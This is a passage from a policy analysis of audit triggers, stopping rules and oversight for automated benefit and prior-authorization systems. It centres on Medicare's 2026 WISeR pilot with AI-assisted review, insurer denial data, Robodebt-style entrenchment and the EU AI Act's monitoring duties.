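The 90 patients are better off, but anyone who relies on appeals can no longer detect the remaining 210 wrongful denials. An auditor would see an appeal rate of about 1% and no reversals, which looks like an excellent record, even though the share of denials that were wrongful would have fallen only from 30% to 23%. Reviewing random unappealed denials would expose the problem, because an insurer cannot predict which files the auditor will draw.

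### What should trigger an audit?

The subcommittee recommended that CMS collect prior authorization data for each type of service and audit insurers whose denial rates rise sharply. It suggested setting a fixed yearly increase that would trigger an audit and assigning more physicians to review those cases. The coverage rules for post-acute care leave a lot of room for judgment, so a wrongful denial can look reasonable until a physician reads the medical records closely.

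Which denials would have been flagged depends heavily on the trigger. If CMS had audited any insurer whose denial rate rose by at least half in a year, UnitedHealthcare's nursing-facility denials would have triggered an audit in 2020, 2021 and 2022, while Humana's and CVS's never would have. But the same rule would have missed UnitedHealthcare's denials for rehabilitation facilities, because their rate rose from 41.8% to 71.4% over two years but by less than half in each year.

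A trigger of ten percentage points would have caught the increases for rehabilitation facilities in 2021 and 2022 but missed those for nursing facilities, where the largest yearly increase was 5.3 points. Nursing facilities accounted for about 60% of the growth in UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials between 2019 and 2022.

CMS could avoid both gaps by counting how many more denials an insurer issued than it would have at the previous year's rate. By that count, UnitedHealthcare issued about 8,100 extra denials for nursing facilities and 6,200 for rehabilitation facilities in 2021.

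Any trigger based on a rising denial rate would have missed CVS, which denied close to 19% of nursing-facility requests every year from 2019 to 2022. Its requests grew by 62% over that period, and its denials rose from about 22,000 to 37,000, more than UnitedHealthcare's 34,000. CVS's enrollment also grew by roughly 40%, so its denials per member rose by only about a fifth. To find out whether a steady rate like this is too high, CMS would have to review a random sample of the insurer's denials without waiting for the rate to rise.

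## What turns a warning into a correction before a system is entrenched?

According to the Senate report, CVS concluded in 2022 that cutting back on prior authorization would cost too much in lost savings. Figures given earlier suggest the scale of those savings. CVS denied about 37,000 requests for nursing facilities that year. If every denial had replaced an average stay of $14,650 with home health visits costing $1,907, the company would have saved about $470 million. The real amount was probably lower, because insurers reverse some denials and some of the patients they refuse end up needing expensive care anyway.

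"Lost savings" also combines savings from rightful and wrongful denials. The inspector general found that 13% of denials across insurers in 2019 were wrongful. If the same share applied here, about $60 million of the $470 million came from refusing care that patients were entitled to. An insurer that never reviews a sample of its denials can't separate the two amounts, so correcting its mistakes looks as expensive as giving up prior authorization.

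### How a system becomes hard to stop

Suppose a welfare agency's new software recovers $4 million a month in overpayments, of which $1 million comes from people who owed nothing. After three months, the agency could correct the error by refunding $3 million. After three years, it would owe $36 million, plus the cost of tracing people who have moved or died. Meanwhile, the finance ministry has budgeted for the full $48 million a year. A manager who stops the software has to explain both the refunds and the budget shortfall, and the refunds grow by $1 million with each month of delay.

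Staff cuts also make a system harder to switch off. Suppose the agency once had 200 caseworkers who each decided 50 cases a week, or 10,000 in total, and now has 80. Without the software it could decide only 4,000 cases and would leave 6,000 people a week waiting, so it would have to choose between wrong decisions and late ones. HMRC was short of experienced staff even before its full launch, which is partly why it moved the payroll check.

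Suppliers have reasons to keep a system running, especially if the customer pays them by results. Other organizations also adapt to it, for example when hospitals hire people to prepare requests. Each person who depends on the system can reasonably object to stopping it in any given month, without the bad faith that some Robodebt officials showed.

### A live test in original Medicare

Medicare is now running a program that drew warnings early enough to act on. On January 1, 2026, CMS introduced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to original Medicare, where prior authorization is rare, as KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes. To be sure of payment for any of 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine, doctors now have to request approval first.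 If they don't, a reviewer checks the claim before Medicare pays it. In each state, one technology company handles the reviews with the help of AI.

CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it chose services with a history of fraud or overuse, some of which can injure patients who don't need them. It also says that software can speed up an approval, but a licensed clinician makes every recommendation against payment.

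The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS starts with the average cost of the service in the region, then applies a discount, the company's percentage and an adjustment for quality. The company gets nothing for a denial that it or an appeal body later reverses, and it can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. Doctors can resubmit requests as often as they like, and the company has to cover the cost each time. CMS argues that these rules discourage wrongful denials.

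How well the quality scores deter unwarranted denials depends on the size of the penalties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained CMS's internal guide to the scores through a lawsuit. According to EFF, low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) puts the companies' share of the savings at up to 20%. Suppose a service costs $5,000 and the company keeps 20%, ignoring the discount. A thousand denials would earn it $1 million, and the largest quality cut would reduce that to $900,000. The company could make up the loss with about 111 more denials, provided they survived resubmission and appeal. The quality score is therefore a weak deterrent by itself, though CMS can also withhold payments altogether or remove a company from the program.

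### Warnings in the first weeks

WISeR is a useful test because CMS did not have to wait for data. The regional contractors that process Medicare claims sent the agency regular status reports on the number of requests and the speed of decisions, according to EFF's inventory of the released records. The companies were supposed to decide within 72 hours, but the reports from the first few months show that they missed this deadline for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days.

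The table combines those records with the letters Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, the congressional request from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), and later reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About December 2025 | Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warns CMS that its software is incomplete and not fully tested; CMS keeps the launch date |
| January 5, 2026 | The program starts accepting requests |
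| February 6 | CMS tells Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases are awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| February 20 | CMS demands a corrective action plan from Innovaccer, whose online portal still does not work |
| February 27 | CMS questions Zyter, in Arizona, about decision letters it never sent |
| March 17 | CMS questions Virtix Health, in Washington, about incomplete letters and its pattern of denials |
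| March 30 | A status report shows that two companies have denied more than 20,000 requests |
| June 22 | Members of the House of Representatives ask CMS for data |
| Around July | CMS orders Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for late decisions |
| September | EFF publishes the first records from its lawsuit |
| October 27 | EFF publishes CMS's letters to the companies |

CMS wrote to Genzeon about the delays about a month after the program started accepting requests, far faster than anything in the Robodebt or MiDAS cases. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said it was meeting the deadlines by February 28.

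The response to Virtix was slower and narrower. In March CMS wrote that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. CMS ordered a corrective action plan about six months after launch, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the program. (The newsletter calls this CMS's first acknowledgment of failures, but the letters released in October show that CMS had demanded a plan from Innovaccer in February.) According to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), the order concerned the 72-hour deadline, not the AI's accuracy. CMS had therefore acted on lateness, which timestamps show. To act on wrongful denials, it would have needed clinicians to review a sample of Virtix's files. CMS says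 it audits the companies' decisions, but in June House members were still asking when it would publish the first audit.

The measured delay depends on which step counts as the end. CMS told Congress that decisions took between one day and about three. The House members objected that this seemed to cover only the company's own decision. A doctor also needs a tracking number to submit the claim, and may get it days later. The members asked for the time to each step, with percentiles as well as averages and medians.

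Their letter also requested most of the measures an auditor would want: the number of requests approved, denied and dismissed, appeal and overturn rates, and the share of denied requests that Medicare eventually paid. They set a deadline of July 15. EFF had asked for records on January 29 and sued on March 25, but the public did not see a status report dated March 30 until September.

### Where the 53% came from

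Yesil (2026) wrote in *Medicare Automated Denial Pilot Triggers High Rejections* that the pilot had driven initial denial rates above 50%, a figure that began to circulate in November 2026. The only rate he gives is 53%, for Washington state, which he attributes to documents from the litigation.

Those are the documents EFF obtained. The March 30 status report covers the first three months at two companies, and EFF says one of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. Virtix is the only company reviewing requests in Washington, so the 53% is almost certainly its denial rate from January through March. That figure covers one of the six states and predates Yesil's article by seven months.

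Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, describes a patient in Washington and reports 5,944 denials revealed by the lawsuit. If those were Virtix's, a denial rate of 53% implies about 11,200 decisions, or more than 900 a week. If CMS had tolerated 5% of decisions arriving late and the true figure was 10%, a sequential test would have needed about 145 requests, less than one working day's worth.

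In Texas, by contrast, 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% after review. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* credits these figures to Washington Post Intelligence and says that physicians at Cohere Health, the Texas company, did the review. The increase therefore came from human review within the company, not from doctors resubmitting their requests.

If the software passes uncertain requests to a physician, as CMS says it must, the 38% of requests not approved at the first stage were not yet denials. EFF's complaint nevertheless presents the 62% first-stage approval rate as a sign that AI was denying too much care. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes a larger error by treating 62% and 84% as the shares of AI denials that humans approved. Out of every 100 requests, physicians approved 22 of the 38 that the first stage left open, or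 58%, which brought total approvals to 84%. The 58% could mean that the software is too cautious, or that it is leaving hard cases to people, as intended.

The complaint also compares Texas with Medicare Advantage, where insurers approve more than 92% of requests. That figure covers all kinds of care, including much that insurers approve routinely, while WISeR covers only services that CMS already suspected doctors of overusing. We should therefore expect a higher denial rate under WISeR, whether or not the denials are right.

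Rates before and after resubmission would be more informative, but CMS had not released comprehensive data on the program by late June. In its plans for WISeR, CMS said it would collect the frequency and outcomes of resubmissions. Suppose Virtix denied 53 of 100 patients' first requests, doctors resubmitted half of those, and Virtix then approved 80% of the resubmissions. The denial rate would be 53% of first requests, 46% of all submissions, or about 32% of patients after resubmission, and all three figures would be correct.

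Dismissals add to the confusion because they are requests that fell outside the program, so the company never judged them. Innovaccer (2026) told Ohio doctors that it was approving about 80% of cases and dismissing about 22%. These add up to more than 100%, so the 80% presumably refers only to requests it judged. Out of 1,000 cases, that would be 220 dismissals, 624 approvals and 156 denials. The denial rate is 20% if dismissals are left out and 38% if they are counted as denials.

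### AI or prior authorization?

Nobody can yet say how much of WISeR's effect comes from AI. In the six states, original Medicare introduced prior authorization for these services and AI-assisted review on the same day, while the other states got neither. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the combined effect of prior authorization, AI-assisted review, faulty portals, and companies with a financial interest in denials.

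*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes the best evidence so far, a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. The study used electronic health records from the program's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell 7% in the WISeR states and rose 14% elsewhere. The other targeted services fell 22% in the WISeR states and 4% elsewhere. Neprash and Barnett estimate that the program reduced injections by about 15% and the other services by about 20%.

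The comparison also had negative controls, services that CMS had planned to include but never did. Use of those services fell by 2% in the WISeR states and rose by 5% elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. The program therefore probably caused most of the drop in the targeted services. Some bias is still possible, since the seven-point gap is about a third of the gap for injections.

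The effect was weaker in the second quarter than in the first. Doctors may have learned how to document their requests, or patients may have postponed treatment and then received it. The study could not determine whether the missing procedures were wasteful, so the fall in injections could be what CMS wanted or a harm to patients who needed them. The study's records were also not limited to Medicare patients.

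Savings are also hard to interpret. On the day WISeR began, CMS separately imposed a flat price for skin substitutes, which are expensive wound coverings. CMS expects this to cut spending on them by 90%, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. A simple comparison of spending before and after January 1 would attribute savings from the new price to WISeR.

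CMS could easily isolate the effect of AI by sending a random share of requests directly to clinicians who don't see the software's output, then comparing their decisions with those on the remaining requests. With about 1,600 requests in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between denial rates of 53% and 48%. Collecting that many requests would take less than four weeks at the pace implied by the Washington figures. CMS could then review a sample of denials from each group to see which group's were more often wrong.

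There is even less evidence about patients. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. The Office of Sen. Cantwell describes a retired mailman named Edgerly, whose back pain kept him at home until WISeR approved his injection more than seven weeks after the first request. He could walk again after the injection. Counting deaths or readmissions would miss a wrongful delay like his. But Hanson points out that CMS's letters to the companies do not establish how many patients lost care they needed.

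### What CMS changed

CMS adjusted the program several times without altering its basic design. According to the version history in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), CMS revised the payment method on December 23, 2025, nine days before launch. On February 27, 2026, it clarified the deadlines for decisions, the exemption program and the definitions of dismissals and partial approvals. The May 1 version made only minor wording changes.

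The February revision may have helped doctors, but it complicates monitoring. If a company recorded certain kinds of requests as denials in January and as dismissals in March, its denial rate would fall even if patients received the same care. An analyst would have to recode the early cases or start a new baseline.

Because CMS had refused to delay the launch, Innovaccer told the agency beforehand that it would automatically approve every request in Ohio until its software was ready. Any denial rate from that period would be close to zero, so using it as a baseline would make the later rate look like an alarming increase.

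The most substantial change was an exemption for doctors whose requests usually succeed. The Washington Post reported that CMS planned to exempt those with an approval rate of at least 90%, starting in July. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* gives a threshold of 80% and says that qualifying doctors received notice on June 1. The exemption lasts a year and spares doctors and patients a lot of paperwork but, like the insurers' exemptions described earlier, it should raise denial rates even if the reviewers are no stricter.

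CMS could still expand its list of services, and a planning document from June 2025 includes air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. A CMS official told KFF Health News, in a story carried by Local News Matters, that the agency was considering no changes to the current list, and acknowledged that it had budgeted for the cost of additional appeals.

### Stopping rules and independent boards

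Clinical trials offer a better model for acting on warnings than a series of letters. Before a large trial starts, researchers write down which results would lead them to stop it. A data monitoring board of outside experts then reviews the results at intervals, without showing them to the people running the trial. The board's members have no stake in the treatment, and they don't have to admit a mistake of their own to recommend stopping.

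*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reports on a Women's Health Initiative trial that gave hormones or a placebo to 16,608 women and was meant to follow them for 8.5 years on average. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping after 5.2 years, because breast cancers had crossed a set limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Because the researchers had chosen that limit before seeing any cancers, they didn't have to argue over whether the number was high enough.

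WISeR has something like a stopping rule. The 2010 law that created CMS's Innovation Center requires CMS to change or end a test unless it expects the test to save money without lowering the quality of care, or to improve care without raising costs. But the law does not specify a measure of quality, a deadline or a numerical threshold, so CMS can always say it still expects improvement. In June the House members asked which benchmarks CMS would use to decide whether to remove a company.

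A simple rule could work. Suppose independent clinicians review 100 randomly chosen denials from each company every month, and CMS will tolerate an error rate of 5%. CMS announces in advance that 11 or more wrong denials in a company's monthly sample will trigger a response. The table shows how often a company would reach that threshold in any one month.

| True share of wrong denials | Chance of 11 or more in a sample of 100 |
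|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 13% | 77% |
| 20% | 99% |

False alarms would still accumulate, since a company with a constant error rate of 5% would have a 13% chance of at least one in a year. Among six such companies, at least one false alarm would be more likely than not. CMS could reduce the risk of an unwarranted pause by first responding to an alarm with a larger sample. If clinicians reviewed another 200 denials within two weeks, and CMS paused denials only if at least 21 of those were wrong, a company at 5% would almost never face a pause, while a company at 13% would still face one about two times in three after any given month's sample.

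Trial boards usually only advise, and that weakness matters even more here. The department running Robodebt received sound legal advice and continued the scheme anyway. A board for a benefit system should be able to publish its recommendations, and the agency should have to give written reasons for refusing to follow them. The board's members also need to be independent of the budget that the savings support.

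### Other ways to keep a system reversible

Stopping rules cover only the harms somebody thought of in advance. An agency can also limit the damage from unexpected harms, or make sure that someone else can see them.

| Remedy | What it changes | What WISeR had | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | The agency decides on its response before it has savings to defend | Possible sanctions, but no published threshold for a pause | It misses unexpected harms |
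| Independent board | People with no stake in the savings judge the evidence | Outside evaluators, with CMS making the decisions | An agency can ignore advice |
| Staged rollout | Early faults reach fewer people | Six states at once | The full version may differ from the pilot |
| Expiry date | Supporters have to make the case for continuing | An end date of December 31, 2031 | Renewal can become routine |
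| Outside access to data | Doctors, researchers and legislators see the warnings | Records released after a lawsuit | Outsiders can't order a change |

A staged rollout would probably have prevented the most harm in WISeR's first months. If CMS had started with one service in each state, the missing letters and broken portals would have delayed far fewer patients. Innovaccer's warning was also a reason to start later in Ohio. But the UK child benefit case shows the limits of a pilot, because HMRC ran one and then removed the step that had made the pilot safer. An agency that changes the process when it expands should treat the expanded version as new.

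Expiry dates are most useful when they fall soon after the first good evidence arrives. WISeR's six-year term gives the companies, hospitals and budget planners plenty of time to adapt to it. A one-year term, renewable only after error rates were published, would have forced a decision at the end of 2026.

Congress has accidentally created something like an earlier expiry date. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left the program running. According to Hanson, that law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents have another chance to stop the program in the next spending law. This is a poor substitute for a planned review because the outcome will depend on the rest of the budget and on which party controls Congress.

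Outside access to data is the cheapest of these remedies and supports all the others. CMS already had the status reports. Publishing their main figures each month would have let hospitals and legislators see Virtix's denial rate in April instead of September. It would also have let CMS correct the misreadings of the Texas figures.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to look for harm after launch. It classifies software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to write a monitoring plan, collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act.

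Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Under Article 26, an organization that uses the system must also monitor it, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

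Article 73 suits sudden failures better than slow ones. If Ruth Alder had lived in Europe, nobody would have reported her death, because nobody connected it with the software. Article 72 is more relevant to her case, but it lets the provider choose which outcomes to monitor, and the records of falls and readmissions belong to hospitals and insurers. The article also sets no false-alarm rate or threshold for stopping, and it doesn't require the provider to publish its findings. It's unclear whether the Act would treat a private insurer's software for deciding claims as high-risk, since the Act's insurance category covers pricing and risk assessment.

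These duties have not yet taken effect for benefit systems. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives new systems 16 more months to become entrenched. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempted high-risk systems already in use before its duties began unless their design later changed significantly, and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

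US rules focus on who makes the decision. Crowell & Moring cite a 2024 federal rule that AI should not be the sole basis for denying coverage. Arizona requires medical directors to exercise independent judgment on denials, and Maryland and Nebraska prohibit denials based solely on an algorithm. California requires a clinician to assess each case individually. Federal law overrides most state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage, so the state protections mainly help people with other private insurance.

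A clinician's sign-off on each denial is a weak safeguard against slow harm. UnitedHealth Group and CMS both say that clinicians make every denial, but that can be true even if the clinicians nearly always follow the software. California's law requires insurers to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically, and Maryland's requires a review at least every quarter. But an insurer could comply by checking whether the software accurately predicts the insurer's own past decisions. Neither these laws nor the federal requirement to publish overall denial rates would make an insurer find out how many patients fell after it ended their care.

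### When is a pause worth its cost?

Regulators who wait for proof will usually act too late, but stopping a system at every signal also does harm. WISeR's reviews spare some patients a useless operation. Halting them would also make it easier for dishonest suppliers to bill for more skin substitutes. The inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on these products had risen by nearly 700% in two years. False alarms also take up the time of the clinicians who check files, and staff who have investigated several may not take the next alarm seriously.

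A simple calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that the system is faulty, H the harm it does in a month if it is, and B the benefit it provides in a month if it isn't. Pausing for a month is better than continuing if pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means

p > B/(B + H)

If a sound system saves $2 million a month and a faulty one does $6 million of harm (H), the regulator should pause once the probability of a fault exceeds 25%. That is far below the standard of proof in a court or a scientific journal, and a higher H lowers the threshold. The main difficulty is valuing H, especially when the harm is a lost month of walking, which a refund cannot restore.

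How disruptive a pause is also depends on what stops. CMS could protect patients in Washington without abolishing WISeR. It could suspend only Virtix's denials, let the software keep approving requests, and have the regional contractor review suspicious claims after treatment. Innovaccer planned a crude version of this, approving everything until its software worked, so a fallback was available from the first day. If the agency keeps recording what the software would have recommended during the pause, it can also learn what happens to patients whose requests it would otherwise have denied.
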